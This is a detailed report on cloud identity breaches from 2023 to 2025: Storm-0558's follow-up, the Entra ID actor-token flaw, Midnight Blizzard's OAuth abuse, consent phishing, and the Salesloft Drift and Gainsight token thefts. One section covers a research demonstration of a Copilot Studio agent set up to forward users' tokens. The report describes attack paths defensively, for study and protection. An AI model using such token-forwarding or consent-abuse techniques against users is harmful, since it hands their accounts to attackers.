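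| Put a hidden mark in genuine tokens | Microsoft might have noticed the forgeries itself | An intruder may discover the mark and copy it |
| Tie each token to a session or request | Investigators would have wasted less time on the theory of stolen tokens | A thief with the signing key can still issue new tokens |

The limit in the first row matters most for trust between organizations. Microsoft could check its own records when a token arrived at its mail service. An unrelated company that accepts Microsoft sign-ins has no such records, so it still has to rely on Microsoft to protect the key.

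The Board made 25 recommendations. It urged Microsoft to consider delaying new features until its security had substantially improved. It wanted cloud providers to keep security logs for at least six months and give them to customers at no extra charge. It also wanted providers to correct false public statements promptly and to publish flaws in their services even when customers had nothing to fix.

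### Microsoft's response

Microsoft's president was less defensive than he had been after SolarWinds. In *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the Board raised and apologized to those affected. He counted 16 of the 25 recommendations as applying to Microsoft and said it was acting on all of them. The company had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security and would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to progress.

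The repairs addressed both technical failures. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that by September 2024 the company had moved the token signing keys of both identity providers to protected hardware, with automatic key replacement. According to TechTarget, the shared library checked more than 73% of the tokens Entra ID issued for Microsoft's own applications at the time of the company's first progress report. By April 2025, Microsoft put the figure at 90%. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* adds that by November 2025 about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines had moved to confidential computing, which protects data during processing.

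Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three security objectives as met, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. Microsoft measured this progress itself, and the panel that had exposed its earlier mistakes was no longer in place to check the figures.

### The empty Board

On January 20, 2025, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security removed all members of the department's advisory committees, including the Board's. In his memo, he gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into US telephone companies. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said that review was in its early stages, and a former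 member expected any successors to have to start again.

Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the department had still announced no new members by late November 2026. Even with members, the Board could not compel testimony. It had praised Microsoft's full cooperation, but a less willing company could have declined to answer. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, objected that nothing held the Board accountable for conflicts of interest. His concern is reasonable for a panel with private-sector members, although none of the 12 who took part in the Microsoft review listed a rival cloud provider as an employer.

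Two bills would create a successor. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA in November 2026. Senator Ed Markey's bill, introduced that September, would set up a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes its purpose as overseeing attacks carried out by AI agents, so it might not cover another intrusion by human spies like Storm-0558's. Both bills went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes them by January 3, 2027.

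### Tokens accepted in the wrong tenant

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from his own test tenant worked in other tenants. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) concluded that he could have taken over almost any organization that used Entra ID. He tried it only in tenants he had permission to test.

The flaw involved actor tokens, which Microsoft's services use internally when one service acts for a user in another. Exchange, for example, might use one to query a tenant's directory, which stores its users, groups and applications. An older directory interface did not properly check that the token came from the tenant whose data was requested. Someone with an actor token from one tenant could therefore pose as any user in another, including a global administrator. From there, an intruder could have reached the organization's mail, files and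 cloud systems.

Mollema also criticized the tokens' design. Microsoft kept no log of the tokens it issued and could not revoke them during the 24 hours they were valid. The tokens also bypassed customers' sign-in rules, so no setting could have protected a particular tenant. The interface gave customers no log of data read through it. Changes usually left an audit record, but it would have looked like a legitimate administrator's work unless the customer knew what to look for.

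Guest accounts would have made the flaw more dangerous. Many organizations give them to their partners' staff, and Mollema showed that an intruder could have used them to move from one tenant to the next. He expected Microsoft's own tenant to be among the first reached, because customers often invite its consultants as guests. He thought the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments were probably safe from an attack that began in the public cloud, because they have their own signing keys.

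Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025. Microsoft fixed it worldwide by July 17, and on August 6 it blocked customers' applications from obtaining such tokens for the older interface. On September 4 it published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. MITRE's record, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), gives the severity as 10.0, the highest possible score, although The Stack (2025) reported it as 9 at the time. Customers had nothing to fix, and the Board had asked for disclosure in such cases.

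Microsoft told The Stack that it had found no evidence of abuse. Its internal records may well support that, but customers can confirm only part of it. They can search their audit records for suspicious changes, but they have no log that would show whether someone had read their directory without changing it.

### Two missing checks compared

| | Storm-0558, 2023 | CVE-2025-55241, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
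| Missing check | Which of Microsoft's two identity providers had signed the token | Which tenant the token came from |
| What an attacker needed | A stolen signing key | An internal token from any tenant, even the attacker's own |
| What a customer could see | Access to mail, with a premium licence | Most changes, but no reading of the directory |
| Who could block it | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Known victims | 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts | None |

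In both cases the relying service accepted a credential without confirming that its source had authority over the account. Protected hardware and frequent key replacement make a key harder to steal and less useful once stolen, but the 2025 flaw required no stolen key. Checking the actor token against a record of issued tokens would have shown it to be genuine, because Microsoft had issued it. Of the Board's proposals, separate keys for each customer would have limited both failures, as would a shared library that checked the issuer and the tenant, provided the older interface used it. Microsoft had reached 90% coverage with its shared library three months before Mollema's report, but a single interface without a proper check still put almost every tenant at risk.

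Microsoft fixed the 2025 flaw in three days, but in 2023 it took 17 days from the State Department's call to the final block. Much of the difference came from the information Microsoft received. Mollema told it which interface was faulty and why, whereas the State Department could report only that someone was reading its mail in an unusual way. Once Microsoft's analysts knew which key the intruders were using, they blocked it in business webmail within a day. If an intruder had found the 2025 flaw first and only read directories, a customer might never have had anything to report, because a rule like Big Yellow Taxi can't detect activity that isn't logged.

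## Microsoft's corporate email, 2023–24: an over-privileged test application

In late November 2023, while the Cyber Safety Review Board was still questioning Microsoft about its stolen signing key, another group began breaking into the company's corporate email. The intruders guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant, then took over an OAuth application that also had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate tenant. This let them read senior executives' messages without forging a token. No AI agent took part in the breach. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments identify it as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which the US government also held responsible for the SolarWinds operation.

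### From a test account to executives' mailboxes

Microsoft (2024) disclosed the breach on January 19, 2024. According to Microsoft's more technical account of January 25, the intrusion went as follows:

1. The intruders tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, a technique called password spraying. They made few attempts and routed them through home internet connections to avoid notice. They got into a test account that had no multi-factor authentication.
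2. From there they took over an old test application that had "elevated access" to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. They created more OAuth applications, along with a new user account in the corporate environment to consent to them.
4. They used the old test application to give the new applications a role that allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online.
5. The new applications signed in to Exchange Online and collected mail.

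Microsoft said the intruders had entered "a very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts but gave no number. The accounts belonged to senior leaders and to staff in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. The intruders copied some emails and attachments, and at first looked for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself.

Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, about seven weeks after it began. Its investigators found the activity in the logs of an Exchange interface that programs use to read mail, and recognized it partly because they knew the group's habits. Searching for known internet addresses would have helped little, because the group kept changing addresses and shared them with ordinary households. Microsoft also found that the group was targeting other organizations, which it began to notify.

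When it disclosed the breach in January, Microsoft reported no evidence that the intruders had reached source code. In March, Microsoft (2024) said they had used information from the stolen mail to enter some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, so a customer could be at risk even if nobody had accessed its tenant. Microsoft contacted those customers and said it had found no evidence that the systems it hosts for customers were compromised. Some of the group's activity, such as password spraying, had increased as much as tenfold between January and February. CISA issued an emergency directive over the breach (CyberQP, *CISA Releases Emergency Directive Regarding Midnight Blizzard’s Microsoft Breach*).

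### How a test tenant could reach a production one

Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asked how an account in a test tenant could have access to executives' email. Microsoft's description of the breach only partly answers this question. Robbins (2024), a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, worked out the likely mechanism in *Microsoft Breach* from that description and from how Entra ID handles applications.

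In Entra ID, an application is registered in the tenant where its developers created it, and the registration holds its credentials. Any other tenant that admits the application has its own entry listing the application's permissions there. A credential added to the registration works in all of those tenants. Robbins inferred that the old application was registered in the test tenant and had powerful permissions in the corporate tenant. If so, anyone who could add a credential to the registration could sign in to the corporate tenant as the application.

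The consent grant therefore let the intruders get from the test tenant into the corporate tenant without needing a network connection between the two or an employee's corporate password. Labeling the application a test did not limit its permissions, and the security of corporate mail depended on the weakest test-tenant account that could control the application.

Other organizations have this arrangement too. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) describes how an outside organization's application can get standing access to a tenant without any user account, and lists privileged permissions for such applications as a common finding.

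Robbins also inferred that the intruders had complete control of Microsoft's corporate tenant. Microsoft had said that the old application gave the mailbox role to the new ones, and only an application with powers equivalent to a global administrator's can do that. The reasoning is strong, but it shows only what the intruders could have done. Robbins was less sure how the test account could take over the old application, and did not know which tenant the intruders had registered the new applications in.

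| What went wrong | Who could have noticed | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A test account had no second factor | The test tenant's administrators | The same administrators |
| Intruders took over the old application | The test tenant's administrators | Those administrators, or the corporate tenant's by removing the application's rights |
| The old application had excessive rights in the corporate tenant | The corporate tenant's administrators | The same administrators |
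| New applications gained access to mailboxes | The corporate tenant's administrators | The same administrators |

Microsoft ran both tenants, so it could have acted at every point in the table. When a vendor's application has similar rights in a customer's tenant, the customer can narrow or remove those rights but can't see how well the vendor protects the credentials. Robbins noted that vendors such as Okta and Quest have applications with legitimate uses for such rights.

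Microsoft said the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products. That is fair but incomplete, since the failure was in how Microsoft had set up and maintained its own tenants. The company had also had time to fix the problem. In 2021, it announced that it was auditing unused privileged accounts and removing unnecessary access (Fortune, 2024).

### Why the access outlives a password reset

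An application signs in with its own credentials, so changing a user's password does not affect it. Midnight Blizzard could have lost the test account and still kept its applications. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* warns that password resets and multi-factor authentication "aren't effective" once a user has approved a harmful application, because the application is outside the organization.

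Microsoft's documentation on application identities gives other reasons they are hard to manage. An application can't respond to a multi-factor prompt. It has to store its credentials somewhere, and often there is no formal process for retiring it. When an employee leaves, someone usually closes her account, but a test application can remain for years after the test.

Organizations can also set rules about where and how people sign in. Microsoft offers a version of these rules for applications, but creating or changing them requires an extra licence. They cover only single-tenant applications registered in the organization's own tenant, not outside vendors' applications or ones that work across tenants. If Robbins was right about where the old application was registered, the corporate tenant could not have used these rules to restrict it.

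The effective remedy is to disable or restrict the application itself. Once an administrator disables an application, it can't obtain new tokens, according to Microsoft's guide to investigating consent attacks. The guide recommends disabling a suspicious application instead of deleting it, because a deleted one may return if another user consents to it. For legitimate applications that need to read mail, Microsoft advises limiting access to the mailboxes they require.

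Microsoft has since eliminated some 730,000 of its own unused applications and 5.75 million of its inactive tenants, according to Dark Reading's September 2024 article *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push*. By Microsoft's April 2025 report, the number of tenants removed had risen to 6.3 million. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had created a separate group of tightly controlled tenants for testing and development, and had completed 78% of a program to reduce applications' high privileges.

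One of Microsoft's measures, directly relevant to this breach, tracks the removal of credentials that could let an intruder cross from one tenant to another. That work was about 94% complete in April 2025 and 98.7% complete by July 2026, when Microsoft also reported having removed 1.4 million unused applications. The remaining 1.3% could still pose a significant risk, since Midnight Blizzard needed only one application.

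### Consent phishing

Midnight Blizzard created a user to approve its applications. In consent phishing, attackers persuade a real employee to do it. The attacker registers an application, often under a name that resembles a popular product, and sends the employee a link. The link opens a genuine consent screen, and if she accepts, the application gets the access she approved. A second factor doesn't prevent this because the employee herself is signing in.

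Microsoft's incident response team found that 99% of consent phishing attacks used some combination of six kinds of permission, which cover mail, contacts, mailbox settings, lists of people, files and notes. Most of the attacks target ordinary employees, who can't approve the most dangerous permissions but can often grant access to their own mail.

Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) describes a suspected case. Several of the company's customers had connected an application called "gamma.com.ai" to their Google accounts, apparently mistaking it for Gamma, a popular AI presentation tool at gamma.app. The application came from an unrelated developer and asked for access to email and files. Material, which sells software for finding and removing such connections, did not report that the application had stolen anything.

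### A consent request behind an AI agent's web page

*CoPhish* (Datadog Security Labs, October 2025) showed that a page hosted by Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building AI agents, could lead people to a harmful consent request. Customers can publish their agents at a Microsoft web address. In the demonstration, a user who opened one of these pages saw what looked like Microsoft's own Copilot, with a login button that led to a consent screen for an application the researchers controlled. Once she approved it, the agent sent her token to them and then chatted with her as normal. The token went out from Microsoft's servers, so her own computer's traffic showed no connection to the researchers.

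The researchers found that ordinary employees were vulnerable if an attacker already had an account in their tenant and could register an application there. Administrators who manage applications were vulnerable even to an outsider, because they could approve far more permissions for far more applications.

Datadog reported no victims. TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* covered the same demonstration, although its headline suggests there were victims. According to TechRadar, Microsoft acknowledged the technique, classified it as social engineering and said it would work to address it.

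The technique did not require the AI model to make a mistake. The researchers had set up the agent to forward the token, and an ordinary web page could have led to the same consent screen. The agent-building service supplied a trustworthy address and a convenient way to forward or use the token. The demonstration is therefore evidence about consent and about hosting other people's agents on a trusted domain, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI agent can resist manipulation.

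The victim's organization could detect the approval, because Microsoft's audit logs record consent to an application. It might have no record of the agent, though, because the attacker could have built it in another tenant. Records were sometimes missing even for an organization's own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that in September 2025 Copilot Studio failed to log four kinds of change, including removing an agent's sign-in requirement and turning off the recording of its conversations. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four by early October, but in November Datadog found that two were again not being logged reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

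### What users can no longer approve by default

Microsoft had offered a setting since 2020 that restricted consent to outside applications from unverified publishers. In 2025 it began changing what employees could approve by default. It announced the first change in June, before Datadog published its demonstration (Microsoft, 2025), and the next on October 2 (Microsoft, *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, 2025). It added eight permissions the following year (Microsoft, 2026).

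| Planned rollout | Access that now needs an administrator's approval by default |
|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Files and SharePoint sites |
| October–November 2025 | Mail, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings |
| June–July 2026 | Additional access to contacts, tasks and lists of people |

The changes affect organizations that let Microsoft manage their consent settings, which is the default for new tenants. Organizations with their own policies keep them, even if those are more permissive. Consent that users have already given remains valid, so a harmful application that someone approved in 2024 may still work.

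Some gaps remain for new requests. Datadog expected the October change to cover all the data-access permissions it had listed except those for OneNote. The restrictions in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* cover reading and changing mail but not sending it. Employees can still approve mail access for six popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird. Entra Diff's *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), which tracks Microsoft's documentation, shows that this exception was still on by default in late August 2026. The exception identifies each program by a unique number, so an imitation with the same name would not qualify.

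The new restrictions do not apply to administrators who manage applications, so Datadog advises warning them about consent phishing. It also advises stopping ordinary employees from registering new applications, which they can do by default.

The new defaults would probably not have stopped Midnight Blizzard, because they limit what users can approve for applications that act on their behalf. The intruders used an existing application's rights to let new applications access mailboxes without a user signed in.

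### How many grants nobody uses

The new defaults leave old consent in place, so the number of existing grants matters. Most of the recent counts come from companies that sell access-management products, and these counts measure different things.

Material Security examined 22,332 applications connected to the Google Workspace environments of 21 customers. It found that 47.2% had been inactive for the past 90 days and 24.5% had permissions that Google classifies as restricted, such as full access to Gmail or Drive. These customers may not be typical of other companies. Another page from the company, *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report*, counts individual grants at 20 customers, with a median of 1,760 per company and 51.5% unused for 90 days. It also gives 24.5% as the share of grants with restricted permissions, although a share of grants would not normally match a share of applications.

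Material also found 1,064 applications that had past users but no active ones. It warns that these applications still hold valid credentials, some issued by former employees' accounts, because suspending an account does not revoke its grants. Elsewhere in the same report, it says that tokens expire when the account behind them becomes inactive. Both statements could be true if the grant stays on record but stops working. In that case, fewer than 1,064 of these applications could still read anything.

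AI tools account for a small but growing share. Material counted 356 public AI and automation applications, 325 of which had first appeared since January 2024. About half of the 356 had sensitive or restricted permissions. Granting broad permissions to a legitimate AI tool can also cause harm, as happened at Vercel in 2026 after an employee gave them to Context.ai.

Offroad, an identity security company, audited 2,890 public application listings on Google's and GitHub's marketplaces, according to Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish*. Offroad judged that 677 of them, or 23%, requested at least one permission beyond their stated function. On Google's marketplace, about 90% of these over-requesting applications sought the right kind of access but too much of it. Developers can't always avoid this, because Google has no permission that lets an application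 edit a spreadsheet without also letting it delete the spreadsheet. The audit also found 49 AI applications with broad powers to change data or send messages.

The widest survey, Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, found that 2.4 million workers left 96% of their 3.6 billion permissions unused. Oso, which sells authorization software, counted workers' permissions in general, so its figure can't be compared directly with counts of OAuth grants.

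Offroad also found 206 applications whose publishers' websites no longer worked. For 89 applications, the publisher's domain was for sale, and a buyer could have posed as the publisher. Google and GitHub check publishers mainly when they approve a listing, so an application can stay listed long after its publisher has disappeared. Offroad reported this to both companies, but neither treated it as a security vulnerability that required immediate action. Two weeks later, all the reported applications were still listed and unchanged.

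## Salesloft Drift and Gainsight, 2025: tokens stolen from software vendors

The vendor behind a consent grant usually stores tokens for all its customers. In August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from one such vendor, Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of companies' tenants in Salesforce, the cloud service where many companies keep their sales and support records. Salesloft's Drift product is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites and passes likely buyers to the sales team. To do this, it needs access to its customers' other systems, most often Salesforce. In November, someone used tokens issued to a second vendor, Gainsight, to get into more Salesforce tenants.

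Drift's agent matters here because it held the tokens. There is no public evidence that anyone manipulated its AI model. The thieves took the tokens from the cloud systems behind the agent, and a calendar tool with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. Salesloft's statement to customers that its "AI Agents are not impacted" answered a question about whether some of its other products would keep working while disconnected from Salesforce, not whether Drift's model had been manipulated.

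### From a code repository to customers' tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. The notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center* give the order of events:

1. From March to June 2025, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs.
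2. During the same months they explored the systems that run Drift and Salesloft's main product. Mandiant found only limited activity on the Salesloft side.
3. They then entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.
4. From August 8 to August 18, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce tenants.
5. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

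The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that nobody yet knew how the intruders had got into the GitHub account. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had also not explained what they did inside its environment. According to Mandiant's final summary, accurate as of September 30, the intruders copied code and took secrets from environment variables, the settings where programs often keep passwords and keys. During the repairs, staff replaced secrets they had found in the code. The intruders may have used a secret from one of these places to get into Drift's cloud environment, but Salesloft has not confirmed this.

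### Why Salesforce accepted the tokens

Every stolen token was genuine. Salesforce had issued each one for a customer's tenant after an administrator there approved Drift. A stricter issuer check would not have stopped the attackers, though it would have kept the 2023 intruders out of the State Department's mail. Requiring a second factor would not have stopped them either, because Drift did not sign in as a human user.

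The only problem was that someone other than Drift was presenting the tokens. A customer could have blocked this by setting Salesforce to accept Drift's tokens only from Drift's own network addresses. *The Salesloft incident* (2025), by the identity company Okta, reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce tenant, and Salesforce refused it because the request came from an unapproved address. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that both vendors had published their addresses before the attacks, so other customers could have set the same rule.

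Okta has a commercial interest in presenting its own precautions as a model, but Salesloft gave similar advice to the companies whose software connects to Drift, telling them to treat a Drift connection from any other address as suspect. Many cloud services don't offer such restrictions, and Okta said setting up its own took significant effort. The restrictions also can't stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the vendor's own systems.

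### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, published an unusually detailed account of what happened in its Salesforce tenant. The company used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it, and Salesforce to manage customer support. The stolen credential gave the attacker access to the text of Cloudflare's support cases.

The intruders signed in on August 12 and spent parts of the next two days learning how Cloudflare organized its records. After nearly 48 hours without activity, they came back on August 16 to count the cases. The next day they switched network addresses and copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

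Salesloft published its first notice on August 20. Cloudflare had no indication that it was involved until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on August 23. Cloudflare finished notifying its own customers on September 2, 16 days after the theft. Those customers had chosen Cloudflare, not Drift, but the safety of their messages to its support staff had depended on a GitHub account at Salesloft.

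Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some customers paste them in anyway. It found 104 of its own API tokens, which let a program use a customer's Cloudflare account, in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. It could not cancel any credentials for other companies' services.

Attackers can use records like these to breach other systems. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded that the main aim of the theft was to collect credentials. The thieves searched the copied data for passwords, Amazon Web Services keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. A thief who finds a working key in a support case can use it to enter the system it opens, and revoking Drift's tokens doesn't prevent this.

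Cloudflare may have seen one such attempt. On August 9, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant, the intruders tried an invalid Cloudflare token. Cloudflare thought the token might have come from another Drift customer's data but could not establish where the intruders got it.

### A reassurance that did not hold

In its notice of August 20, Salesloft announced a "security issue" and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that the notice did not mention stolen tokens. Salesloft also told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the issue did not affect them, and later repeated this as a finding.

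The finding was wrong. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The thieves could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift. Google revoked the tokens, switched off the integration, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to Krebs on Security, the stolen tokens were for hundreds of services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, although the theft of a token does not prove that the thieves used it.

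The software company Elastic had received no notification, but it investigated because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce tenant was untouched, but that the thieves could have accessed one email account through Drift Email. Elastic could have missed this exposure if it had relied on the reassurance.

Sophos, a security company, was less exposed. It had never connected Drift directly to Salesforce, and its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down its own Drift integrations in April. Sophos still had to ask its suppliers whether their use of Drift had put Sophos's data at risk, and as of September 3 one had not answered (Sophos, 2025).

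Salesloft's request to reconnect was risky too. Mandiant dated the intrusion from March 22 to September 5, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. A customer who followed the instructions on August 20 gave a new token to a vendor that was still investigating how it had lost the old one. Salesforce removed this risk on August 28 by disabling Drift's connection. There is no public sign that the intruders took any of the new tokens, and Salesloft reported no ongoing malicious activity at the time. Still, leaving the connections closed until Mandiant had finished its investigation would have been safer.

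| What went wrong | Who could have noticed | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders entered Salesloft's GitHub account | Salesloft | Salesloft |
| They reached the tokens in Drift's cloud environment | Salesloft | Salesloft |
| They used the tokens from unfamiliar addresses | Salesforce, and any customer watching its Salesforce logs | Salesforce and Salesloft for everyone; each customer for its own tenant |
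| Support cases contained working passwords and keys | The company storing the cases, and the customers who had sent them | Either, by deleting or replacing the credentials |

### Gainsight's old tokens

Gainsight sells software for managing relationships with existing customers, and many companies connect it to Salesforce. On November 19, 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight that somebody was using the connector's tokens from addresses that did not belong to Gainsight. Salesforce revoked all active tokens for Gainsight's applications the same day.

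Gainsight's technical account, *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, reports that the thieves tested about 250 tokens on October 22 to see which still worked. They used the working ones between November 16 and 19. On November 20, someone claiming to be the attackers emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens, the oldest from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023.

Mandiant and CrowdStrike, another security firm, found no sign of an intruder in Gainsight's logs, which went back only one year, and could not identify where the tokens had come from. The stolen tokens had all been in Gainsight's systems at the same time only around August 2023, so Gainsight concluded that the thieves had obtained them then, either from its own systems or from somewhere outside its control. In making repairs, it assumed that its own systems were the source.

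Gainsight's reasoning is good evidence of when the set was compiled but weaker evidence of when it was stolen, because a thief could have taken an old copy much later. Gainsight searched its current systems and backups and did not find the set, so a recent theft from there is unlikely, but the thief could have taken a copy kept elsewhere.

However the tokens got out, they should not have worked in November 2025. Gainsight acknowledged that a token could stay valid indefinitely unless someone revoked or replaced it. It has since arranged for tokens to refresh every few hours and each refresh token to work only once. Under that system, a copy made in 2023 would have become useless as soon as Gainsight's own software next refreshed the connection.

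Each customer could see only a small part of the attack. Brent Krempges of Gainsight explained in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS (ARCHIVE)* (2025) that each abused token opened only one customer's tenant. On October 22, a customer could therefore have seen at most the test of its own token, while Salesforce could have seen some 250 tests against the same vendor's connections. Salesforce raised the alarm 28 days later. On November 21, Gainsight advised customers to review the previous four weeks of Salesforce activity, a period that began two days after the tests.

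### What the attackers said about Drift

In *Threat actors have reportedly launched yet another campaign*, a spokesperson for a group calling itself ShinyHunters told Dissent (2025) that the group was behind the Gainsight thefts. The spokesperson also threatened to publish data from both the Salesloft and Gainsight campaigns if Salesforce did not meet the group's demands. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*, a member told BleepingComputer that the group had used secrets stolen in the Drift theft to break into Gainsight.

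| Question | What the companies and investigators reported | What the attackers claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Who used Gainsight's tokens? | Google judged that it was probably ShinyHunters | ShinyHunters |
| How did they get the tokens? | Mandiant and CrowdStrike could not find the source | By breaking into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft |
| Did they get into Gainsight's systems? | Investigators found no evidence of it in a year of logs | Yes |

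Gainsight's findings count against the claimed link, though it seems plausible because the Drift thieves were looking for this kind of secret. Gainsight's logs covered the whole period after the Drift theft, and an intruder who entered in the autumn of 2025 would have found current tokens, not tokens more than two years old. The claim could still be partly true if a secret from the Drift data gave access to another place where the old tokens were stored. No company involved has confirmed the link.

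Some reports still treated the link as settled. A summary in TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* states that the attack "stems from" the Salesloft breach. The article also says the attackers had named several large companies as victims, none of which had confirmed it.

Google's attribution also leaves open whether the attackers used anything from the Drift theft in the Gainsight thefts. Around the start of September, Google analyst Austin Larsen told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence tying the Drift theft to ShinyHunters. He thought the people boasting about it on Telegram knew only what the press had reported. In November, he told CyberScoop that ShinyHunters was probably behind the Gainsight thefts. CyberScoop linked both campaigns to the same group or its associates. But even if the same people carried out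 both, they could have done the second without using anything from the first.

### Counting the victims

Larsen told the news site The Record (*Salesloft*) that Google knew of at least 700 victims of the Drift theft. SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack* said that roughly 700 companies "might have been affected" and noted that Salesloft had given no number. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentioned only "a small number" of customers. For the Gainsight case, the vendor Obsidian Security repeated the attackers' figure.

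| Case | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | "A small number" of customers | Salesforce, August 2025 |
| Drift | At least 700 victims | Google's Larsen, in The Record |
| Drift | 22 companies that had publicly confirmed it | The Hacker News, September 2025 |
| Drift | About 760 Salesforce tenants and 1.5 billion records | TechRadar |
| Gainsight | Three customers, then a longer list | Salesforce, as reported by Krempges |
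| Gainsight | More than 200 "potentially affected" tenants | Google's Larsen, in CyberScoop |
| Gainsight | About 285 tenants | The attackers, as relayed by Obsidian Security |
| Both | "Almost 1000 organisations" | The attackers, speaking to Dissent |

The 22 companies were about 3% of the 700 in Google's count. They are not a representative sample, because security companies, whose customers expect disclosure, were among the quickest to come forward. SecurityWeek counted more than a dozen such companies.

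The figures for Gainsight are harder to interpret. The attackers' figure of 285 tenants matches the number of tokens in the file that Mandiant received, so the attackers may have been counting the tokens they held rather than the tenants they entered. Semjonova reported in *Hackers Stole Data from 200 Companies Following Salesforce-Gainsight Breach* that Google had confirmed thefts from more than 200 companies, but Larsen had described the tenants to CyberScoop only as "potentially affected".

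Gainsight said that by late November only about 23% of the 285 tokens, or roughly 66, still existed in its systems, because customers had replaced the others over the years. If the replaced tokens had also stopped working at Salesforce, the thieves could have used the file to enter no more than about 66 tenants. But Salesforce may have kept accepting old tokens after Gainsight stopped storing them. Salesforce would know whether it did, but it has not published a total.

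### When a platform cuts off a vendor

A customer can revoke only its own consent grant, but Salesforce can revoke a vendor's tokens in every tenant at once, without waiting for thousands of administrators to read a notice. It did this with Drift in August and Gainsight in November.

Disabling a vendor's applications also disconnects customers whose data the thieves never accessed. On August 28, Salesforce disabled every Salesloft application, although Salesloft had seen no evidence of malicious activity in its main product. Salesloft's users could no longer bring in records from Salesforce or see their sales forecasts. Salesforce restored everything except Drift on September 7.

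Gainsight's customers waited longer. *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (Krempges, 2025) shows that Salesforce approved the reconnection of Gainsight's main product on December 10, three weeks after cutting it off. By then, Zendesk, HubSpot and Gong, whose services also exchange data with Gainsight, had independently suspended their connections. Google had also disabled some of Gainsight's OAuth applications, which locked out people who signed in to Gainsight with Google accounts. Each company ran its own review, and Zendesk was the last of the three partners to reconnect, on about December 24. Okta wants services to adopt common standards for sharing such warnings and revocations.

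Salesforce's decision looks right despite its drawbacks. To revoke only the stolen tokens, it would have had to know which ones the thieves held. Its first list had three customers, and it sent a longer one two days later. If it had revoked only those three customers' tokens, the thieves could have kept using the other stolen tokens in the meantime.

Mass revocation did not cover the API keys that some Drift customers had used to connect other services. The customers had created these long-lived credentials themselves and had to cancel each one at the service that had issued it. Some Gainsight customers had until February 13, 2026, almost three months after the alarm, to replace old keys for services such as Jira and ServiceNow. Revoking a vendor's access also does not protect secrets in data that thieves have already copied. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, told its members to replace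 any keys or passwords they had stored in Salesforce fields that Gainsight could read.

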